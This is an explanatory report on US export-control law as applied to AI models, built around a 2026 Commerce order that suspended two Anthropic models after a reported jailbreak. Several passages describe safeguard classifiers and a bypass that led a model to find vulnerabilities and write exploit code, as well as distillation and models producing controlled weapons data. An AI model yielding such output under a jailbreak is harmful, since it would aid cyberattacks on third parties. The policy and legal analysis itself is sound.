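# Export controls as a tool for AI model safety, and the uncertainty they create for deployment

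## How US export controls work and what they could control in an AI model

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreign countries and foreign people. Governments use them mostly for national security and foreign policy, above all to keep weapons and the means of making them away from adversaries. The controls that matter for artificial intelligence cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as fast computers. These controls usually require the exporter to apply for a government license, which the government may grant, refuse or grant with conditions. They rarely ban exports outright. An exporter that is refused a license can lose the sale, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) says that Congress and the executive branch have worked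 for decades on how to balance security and competitiveness.

Three US departments administer most export controls. The State Department licenses weapons and munitions, the Treasury handles restrictions based on financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department regulates dual-use technology, including advanced chips (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). Commerce draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the power to the President and directs him to use it primarily through Commerce, according to the Government Accountability Office's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

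Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, the EAR apply to almost every item inside the United States, almost every US-origin item anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology. An item can be "subject to the EAR" and still need no license, as is normal for ordinary commercial goods. Software and information published so that anyone can obtain and share them are generally outside the EAR. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that BIS generally cannot use the regulations to stop the release of free and open-source software. This has the awkward result that a company that keeps its AI model private is subject to the EAR, while a company that lets anyone download its model may be largely outside them.

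### When an export needs a license

BIS's *Part 732* lists five questions for an exporter to work through: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what other conduct is involved, such as financing or shipping goods for a weapons project.

Exporters classify their own products using the Commerce Control List, a published catalog of more than 3,000 items. Each entry has a classification number (ECCN), a technical description and the government's reasons for controlling the item. Exporters can ask BIS for a ruling, but misclassifying a product does not excuse them from needing a license. Anything subject to the EAR that no entry describes falls into a residual class called EAR99.

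The exporter next checks the destination, because the same item may need a license for one country but not for another. Instruments for measuring gravity, for instance, fall under ECCN 6A007, which is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter looks up those reasons in the Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons across the top. If there is an X where the country and any of those reasons meet, the shipment needs a license unless one of the EAR's standing exceptions applies.

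Whether an export needs a license can now depend on where the buyer is headquartered, as well as where the item is sent. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters of advanced chips need a license to supply companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies wherever the company's subsidiary operates.

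### Three ways a control attaches

The control list is the most visible of the three. Each entry is public, applies to every exporter and defines the controlled item by technical parameters, so a company can tell whether a product is covered before building or selling it. Companies can also use those parameters to design around the entry. After BIS restricted advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall just within the limits and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China. BIS closed that gap a year later. Allen and Goldston recount that by then the Chinese company DeepSeek had a supply of H800s, which it used to train its R1 model.

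A control can also depend on the recipient or the purpose, whatever the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, people and institutions that exporters may not supply without a license. In December 2022 it added Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. Rules about purpose are broader. They require a license to export any item subject to the EAR, even one that isn't on the Commerce Control List, if the exporter knows it will help someone develop, make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability of such use or deliberately avoids finding out. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University traces these "catch-all" controls to the early 1990s, when the government wanted to keep widely available goods out of weapons programs.

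A companion rule controls conduct instead of items. It forbids US persons, including companies, from supporting such weapons programs anywhere in the world, even with wholly foreign or freely published software. An American who used a downloaded model to help design a biological weapon abroad would already be breaking this rule, and the Institute for Law & AI notes an argument that merely giving someone access to a model could, in some circumstances, count as unlawful support. On paper, the law has covered some of the worst uses of AI for years. The difficulty is that a company serving a model to millions of people will seldom know what any of them intends, whereas a seller of machine tools with a few hundred customers can look into each one.

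An is-informed letter is a private notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for stated transactions, including transactions in items that no list entry covers. The requirement applies regardless of what the exporter knows, because BIS has judged the risk itself. BIS's power to send these letters comes from its rules on end uses and end users. Under the rule on foreign military intelligence, for example, BIS may notify a company that specific exports need a license because of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military-intelligence work in countries such as China and Russia. It then reviews any application with a presumption of denial.

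A letter is also much faster than a list entry. On August 26, 2022, BIS sent Nvidia a letter that required a license, effective immediately, to export certain chips to China and Russia. The public rule came six weeks later. But competitors and customers cannot read such a letter, so they have to guess whether its reasoning applies to them.

### Exports that never leave the country

US law treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. Release means making the material known to someone, for example by letting them inspect it or by explaining it aloud. Suppose a German engineer on a work visa joins a company in California, and a colleague opens a file of controlled source code and explains it to her. The colleague has made an export to Germany. If exporting that code to Germany requires a license, the company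 needed one before the colleague opened the file.

An individual is a foreign person if they are not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected person such as a refugee. If the engineer had a green card, the same conversation would not be an export. If she had moved from Germany to Canada and become a permanent resident there before coming to California, the export would be to Canada, because BIS uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

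The definition of a deemed export covers source code, the text that programmers write and read, but expressly excludes object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. So the engineer can run a compiled program in California without a deemed export taking place, but showing her how the program works inside is a deemed export. The University of Pittsburgh's compliance guide, *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, applies the same distinction to equipment: a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled item without an export license, but may need one to receive the technology or source code behind it.

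According to CSET, export controls cannot cover activity that takes place wholly within the United States and involves no foreign person. For example, other laws would have to address an American who misuses an American model at home against an American target.

### The parts of an AI system

"Controlling an AI model" can mean restricting any of several quite different things, and the EAR treat them differently.

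Chips come first in the chain of production and are best suited to export control, because they are physical and countable and few companies can make them. BIS has restricted the most advanced chips since 2022, and in November 2026 it issued a rule on their remote use (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Those companies can use the computing power they rent to train or run their own models. Chip controls affect who can build powerful AI, but they don't restrict a finished American model that foreign customers can already use.

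Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, are enough to run it. Anyone with a copy of the weights file can run the model on their own machines without the developer seeing how it is used, and can retrain it to remove its restraints. Theft or transfer of the weights is therefore the closest thing in AI to the loss of a controlled item. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave weights their own control list entry, ECCN 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary, the entry applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. For the weights it covered, the license requirement applied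 worldwide, even to weights that a developer produced abroad with controlled chips. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights to most destinations.

The entry for model weights had little practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In May 2026, GAO found that Commerce had taken none of the formal steps to rescind the rule and that it remained legally in effect, so the entry was still on the control list.

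Source code is the software that trains and runs the model. The deemed-export rule was written with this kind of material in mind, and AI companies with foreign engineers have to consider it in their daily work. But source code without the weights does not give anyone the trained model. American courts have held that source code can be protected speech under the First Amendment, but the Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government may have a stronger case for restricting weights, which control what a computer does and are unreadable to humans.

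Export controls might also cover remote access to a running model. Most customers never hold the weights or code. The model stays on the provider's servers, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can monitor how they use the model and cut one off at any time, which gives it more control than an exporter of machinery has. But nothing is shipped in the ordinary sense, and lawyers disagree about whether such use is an export at all.

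Finally, export controls could apply to a model's individual outputs, the text or computer code it returns. The EAR apply to information only if it counts as "technology", roughly the know-how needed to develop, produce or use an item. Working instructions for building a listed device might qualify, unless they were already public, but a translated menu does not. Controlling outputs would target the danger most directly, because harm comes from particular answers. It would also require judging each answer as the model produces it, a task suited to a filter rather than a licensing office.

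Developers do build such filters, which are one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Another kind is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block, for instance by disguising the request. It doesn't alter the weights or the source code, so it gives no reason to change the model's place on the control list. It gives a user access to more of the model's abilities, and that user may as easily be American as foreign.

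On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic shut off its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government, citing a reported jailbreak, ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, including those inside the United States. Commerce had sent is-informed letters before, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The order made it a practical question whether law built around foreign destinations and foreign persons suits a risk that comes from what a model can do, and how much the unpredictability of that law hurts the companies that deploy models and the customers who rely on them.

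## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, three days before the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a program in which companies and agencies use its models to find and repair software weaknesses. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like attempts to get help with hacking. Those requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead.

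When Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April, it warned that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute widely. By early June, about 200 firms had access, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Before the launch of Fable 5, US and British government testers, outside organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said at launch that it did not expect any model's safeguards to be perfect.

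### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the model's safeguards with the White House. According to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*).

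By Friday morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were discussing what to do. Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They say they heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false." A person close to the company says that officials first asked for him around noon and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. He took part in three calls. Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Amodei argued that such a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a broad jailbreak.

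The Commerce Department's letter, which named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic shut off both models for all users that night because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Its other models stayed available. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some Glasswing members also kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview.

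### What the June 12 letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Amodei. It was an is-informed letter, like the one that BIS sent Nvidia in 2022. Anthropic now needed an individual license before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report that quotes the letter, adds that the requirement was to last "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He also explained how to apply for a license. Until Commerce granted one, Anthropic could not give any foreign user access without defying the letter, although it was not formally a ban.

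The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. It also covered organizations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations define a foreign person to include entities not incorporated in the United States.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal powers. One was a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the EAR's rule on foreign military intelligence, which is aimed at countries such as China and Russia, but the letter went well beyond those countries. The letter also relied on the premise that using a model remotely can count as an export, which many lawyers doubt.

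News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he wrote of a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The Bloomberg report says he gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. These accounts are compatible because Lutnick had to assert a risk of diversion to use the military-intelligence rule, but could do so without giving supporting facts. In its statement that night, Anthropic presented the jailbreak only as its "understanding" of what had prompted the order.

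### The June 26 letter

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and the two sides talked almost every day. Anthropic's negotiators included Tom Brown, a co-founder and chief compute officer, who met Lutnick. Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. By June 15, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18, members of the House sent a letter asking Commerce what evidence it had required and how it distinguished these models from others with overlapping abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer sued on June 23.

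On June 26, two weeks after the original order, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Without the exemption for foreign employees, a listed American company would have had to keep the model away from any engineer on a work visa.

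Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes more of the letter. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, but did not say what that work would involve. He reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of organizations "at any time." The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

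Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense because the government could approve its users by name. Fable 5 was open to the public, so preventing misuse of its most dangerous abilities depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

### The June 30 letter and the return of Fable 5

During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

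On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that a license was "no longer required" to export or transfer the Mythos or Fable models, including to foreign persons in the United States. In the letter itself, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports from a copy that Reuters saw:

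- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The commitment on protocols is the broadest, because it covers models that Anthropic had not yet released. In its own announcement, the company promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks.

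Lutnick kept Commerce's power to reconsider the decision and require a license again if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to the letter quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. A change of circumstances could be almost anything, including a jailbreak that nobody has found yet, so Anthropic can't rule out another order by keeping its commitments. The firm also notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are not public.

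The license requirement lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, but the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days because Anthropic restored it on July 1. Some sources therefore count 18 days and others 19. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible. Organizations on the June 26 list could get Mythos 5 back after about two weeks.

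### Limits on Mythos 5 after June 30

Sources also disagree about whether the June 30 letter lifted all restrictions on Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) wrote in mid-July that the government had "partially reversed" its restriction. But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Commerce cleared both models at once, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a return to the situation before the order. The license requirement did end for both models, since Lutnick himself withdrew the June 12 controls on them.

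Access took longer to recover. As of June 30, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for the US organizations approved four days earlier, and it was still "coordinating" with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. On July 1 it announced that access to both models was "restored," but didn't say who had Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published on July 2, still describes wider access as under negotiation. The European Union, for example, had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, then lost it within days. Chatham House could only presume that the EU would now get it back.

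The government continued to influence who could use Mythos 5 for at least a short time after the legal restriction ended. Anthropic had always chosen who could use the model, so a short list of users isn't by itself evidence that a government restriction remained. But the company was now consulting the government about the list, even though it no longer needed a license. It may have done so voluntarily or under its commitment on protocols.

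### Why the government says it acted

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case the day after the order. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model. He said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put keeping a consumer product on the market ahead of safety. In his account, the government used export controls reluctantly. A White House official likewise called them "a last resort," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

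Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude as much as about the flaw. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had not taken the request seriously enough and had damaged the government's trust in it. Administration officials also said the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced Mythos model, which is more than Anthropic accepts. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt that it had "proof."

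Officials may also have acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reports this in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing an unnamed source. The suspicion would fit the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence. But it was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access with it (Fortune, 2026). A single anonymous report of a suspicion is weak evidence, and Sacks's account of the jailbreak doesn't depend on it.

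Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the decision to a House committee on July 14. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said when a member asked about Jassy's warning. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier AI models. He also presented the restrictions as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing such models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

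Kessler's testimony is consistent with Amazon's warning having started the process, since officials could have received the warning and then assessed it themselves. They would have had only about a day to do so between Jassy's warning and the letter, but the government already knew the model from testing it before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the deployment. If that is true, Amazon's new information was more important to the decision than Kessler's answer suggests.

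### Anthropic's account

Anthropic agrees that the bypass existed but disputes how much it mattered. On June 12 the company said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. It concluded that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In its June 30 post, Anthropic also acknowledged the code that demonstrated an exploit, but maintained that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, citing its own tests in which weaker models produced the same results.

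Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. It said that by the night of the order it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, though it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law, and that this order didn't meet that standard.

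The charge that Anthropic "refused" combines two claims, that it would not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked and that it would not repair the flaw. The first is evidently true, since the model was still running when the letter arrived. The two sides dispute the second. Anthropic did produce a fix within 18 days, which shows it was able to act, though by then it had a strong commercial reason to.

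The public evidence on the severity of the bypass favors Anthropic, with some reservations. Many outside security experts sided with the company. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, the body that Kessler named as the government's assessor thought well of the safeguards the jailbreak bypassed. But this account comes from Anthropic's own announcement, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. Kessler named no specific finding in the testimony that S&P Global reported, so outsiders can't compare the government's evaluation with Anthropic's tests.

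### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department when the export order was issued. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After contract talks broke down, the department declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, a designation no American company had received before, and Anthropic was challenging it in court. Two days after the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move."

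Hegseth's post encouraged suspicion that the government had singled Anthropic out. Another reason to suspect this, which the law professor Rozenshtein mentions, is that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If those abilities were the danger, it is hard to see why only one company needed a license. The government would presumably answer that only Anthropic had declined to withdraw a model after a warning.

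Other facts make a vendetta less likely. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors. The officials who dealt with the company that Friday came mainly from the White House, the Treasury and Commerce, and Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need the Defense Department's formal approval. On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, Anthropic's rival OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, although Anthropic had received an order with the threat of prosecution. None of this rules out hostility as one motive among several. The bad relations may also have made officials less willing to accept the assurances Amodei gave by phone.

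## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

Lutnick's letter of June 12 required a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even though customers who use these models never receive a copy. The order was lawful only if the models were items subject to the EAR and letting someone use them counted as exporting them. Mayer Brown describes both positions as new for the Commerce Department.

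It isn't obvious what the export would be. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether it is the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. Rozenshtein's categories are easier to test against the regulations: Commerce might be controlling the weights, the dangerous answers a model can produce, or all use of the running model. The legal basis is strongest for a control on weights, which would hardly affect customers, and weakest for a control on all use, which would affect every foreign customer.

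### Whether a model is "technology"

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. A model that customers use over the internet has to be software or technology, and which one it is matters for foreign people inside the United States. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code. Weights are unreadable to humans and are meant for a machine to run, so they look more like object code than source code. If a model were only object code, an engineer on a work visa in California could use it without an export occurring. Commerce can bar her, as the June letter did, only if the model is technology.

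In the EAR, "technology" means information necessary for the development, production, use, operation or repair of an item, according to *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Defense Department's technology-security agency. Information therefore counts as technology only in relation to an item, as drawings of a turbine blade do because they are needed to make the blade.

The control list has a narrower test. It covers technology "required" for developing, producing or using a listed item, according to the University of Washington's copy of the *General Technology Note*. Lutnick did not have to meet that test, because the military-intelligence rule he relied on applies to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. He still had to meet the basic definition, and Mayer Brown points out that his letter named no item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary.

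One candidate is hacking software, since the government was worried about a model that finds vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them. But people wrote such software long before AI models could, so a model is helpful but not obviously necessary for writing it. A better candidate is the AI system itself, because Fable 5's weights are information necessary to operate it. BIS evidently regarded weights as technology in 2025, when it put them in the part of the control list reserved for technology.

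The definition's notes also list "models", along with blueprints and diagrams, as a form that technology can take. Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, well before today's AI models. It may therefore help the government less than it appears to.

### A control on the weights

Export rules are easy to apply to model weights, and Harvard Law Review concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. A company that copies its weights to a data center in Frankfurt sends an item out of the United States, and a researcher in California who opens the weights file for a foreign colleague there probably makes a deemed export. Sharing a password requires the same authorization as sharing the file if the person sharing it knows that this will release the contents to someone who isn't allowed to have them.

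But customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, possibly including the researchers it needed to repair the safeguard that worried the government. It might not even cover all of those employees, since a foreign lawyer or salesperson who only types questions into the model gets only its answers, as a customer does. The June order applied to such employees too, so it makes sense only if Commerce was controlling something broader than weights.

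### Whether an answer releases the model

When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a program she has written, the model runs on a server in the United States, and the server returns a few paragraphs of text. BIS's rules on scope define an export to another country as an actual shipment or transmission of an item. In this case only the text crosses the border, and the model's weights stay on the server.

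If she were in California, Commerce would instead have to find a release, which means revealing technology or source code to her. The model's reply doesn't show her the weights, architecture, or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this kind of exchange as a release of the model's technology.

The current definition of "release" comes from BIS's June 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained at the time that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Similarly, under the EAR, someone who can access a properly encrypted file but cannot read it has not received its contents.

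The exclusion of object code partly supports this reading. Running a compiled program doesn't show a foreign engineer how it works, and prompting a model shows her even less because she doesn't hold a copy. But the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. Sending a compiled program abroad is still an export, so the exclusion doesn't settle the case of the engineer in Toronto, which depends on whether Anthropic sent her anything besides an answer.

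The government could try to rely on a provision on software keys that BIS added in December 2024. Under it, a key that unlocks software needs the same authorization as the software itself. API customers also receive a key, which they need to use the model, so the provision might cover API keys if read literally. But BIS seems to have written it for software that the customer also receives, since it refers to the "initial export" of the software and the key associated with it. If the software stays on the provider's server, no such export has occurred.

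Commerce might also argue that Congress gave it more power than the EAR now use. The EAR's introduction to these definitions leaves room for that argument, because the definitions describe how far BIS has exercised its authority, not how far that authority extends. Congress has long tolerated the deemed-export rule, so BIS could perhaps redefine "release" by regulation to include remote use. Lutnick's letter, however, changed no definition. He cited ECRA's section on interim controls, but Harvard Law Review finds nothing in the statute that makes access an export. It also doubts that Commerce can follow the example of the Treasury, whose sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, because those sanctions rest on a different statute.

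The export attorney Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, nevertheless finds the government's case persuasive. She writes that if a jailbreak could give foreign persons access to hacking abilities, the conservative course is to stop the deemed export first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it assumes that a deemed export was taking place.

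### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS had already answered a very similar question for cloud-computing companies in advisory opinions, which are written replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to their business. In January 2009, it told one company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

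BIS added, however, that a provider that sends its customers controlled software or nonpublic instructions is exporting them. It also said that the separate rule against supporting weapons programs applies to a provider that knows its service will directly assist such a program.

The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with a cloud provider's foreign IT administrators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains that the provider needed no deemed-export license for them, because it was not the exporter of the data customers kept on its servers.

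BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the most relevant to AI. It concerned customers who use all of an application's features on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS found that no software was exported. It applied this conclusion even to certain encryption programs that governments in many countries needed a license to download, so those governments could use the programs on a server in the United States without one. DeButts (2014), writing for a law firm, thought this opinion completed the guidance on how cloud providers could serve foreign customers without export authorization.

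Someone who prompts Fable 5 is in much the same position as the customer in the 2014 opinion. BIS still includes all three opinions in its public list, *Advisory Opinions*, and Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on them.

The opinions are not conclusive. BIS limited the 2009 opinion to the facts it was given, which were that customers supplied their own data and the provider could not see what they ran. An AI company, by contrast, supplies the program and can monitor customers' requests. In 2014 BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context," without explaining when. That leaves room to argue that a model exports technology through the content of its answers.

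Even so, the opinions show how Commerce read its own rules for 17 years. The new reading would have been easier to defend if Commerce had announced the change and explained it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argues in its lawsuit that the new reading does not easily follow from the statute or the regulations.

### Distillation

The government's best reply is that enough use of a model amounts to copying it. In distillation, someone sends a trained model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model, which gains some of the first model's abilities. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. Anthropic would find this risk awkward to deny, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have distilled its models. According to Hoefer, the reported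 concern about a China-linked group was partly that an adversary could distill Mythos.

This is a serious argument about what an adversary can gain, but it fits the EAR less well. Someone who distills a model trains a separate set of weights that behaves similarly, and never obtains the original weights. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a release of source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should matter for a model if it doesn't matter for object code.

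That comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be easier than reverse engineering when a program can automatically send a model huge numbers of questions. But the legal test is what a transaction reveals, and one conversation reveals very little about a model's weights.

The distillation argument also supports a narrower license requirement than the government needs. A laboratory that wants to distill a model has to send far more requests than an ordinary customer, which might justify requiring a license for mass querying or for access by particular laboratories. The argument does not explain why Anthropic should need a license to serve an ordinary customer, such as a translator in Lyon who asks three questions a day.

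Commerce could avoid the problem of release by saying that it controls the model's answers, since they do cross the border and are useful for developing another model. It would then have to show that answers can count as technology.

### A control on dangerous outputs

Rozenshtein thinks some answers are arguably exports, because information necessary to develop or use software for cyberattacks could be technology, and the provider plainly sends each answer to the user. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* goes further, arguing that existing law clearly covers some outputs. The definitions of controlled information depend on what the information is for, not on whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. A schematic for a missile guidance system would be equally dangerous whether it came from a chatbot or a leaked document.

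There is some evidence that models can produce such material. The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on the State Department's arms-export rules, tested models from four leading US developers with straightforward questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled weapons data in at least one of the categories tested. The institute presented this as a proof of concept and did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate. It also tested against the State Department's rules, which have a narrower exclusion for public information than the EAR. We therefore can't infer from the result how often models produce information that BIS controls.

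If a model's answer is subject to export controls, someone must be its exporter. In 2009 BIS decided that a cloud company was not the exporter when a customer exported data from the customer's own computations. Just Security argues that an AI company differs because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to apply, while the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability under the export rules is strict, so a company would not automatically escape it by showing that the user had jailbroken the model.

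Companies would find such a control very hard to obey. Experts may need hours to classify a single piece of information, and the result depends on who would receive it and where. Just Security gives the example of information that a company could send to a Canadian in Canada without a license. Giving the same information to a South African in the United States might be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia might be forbidden. Users can also lie about who and where they are. A company could block every technical subject that the rules cover, but then its model would be of little use to engineers and researchers anywhere.

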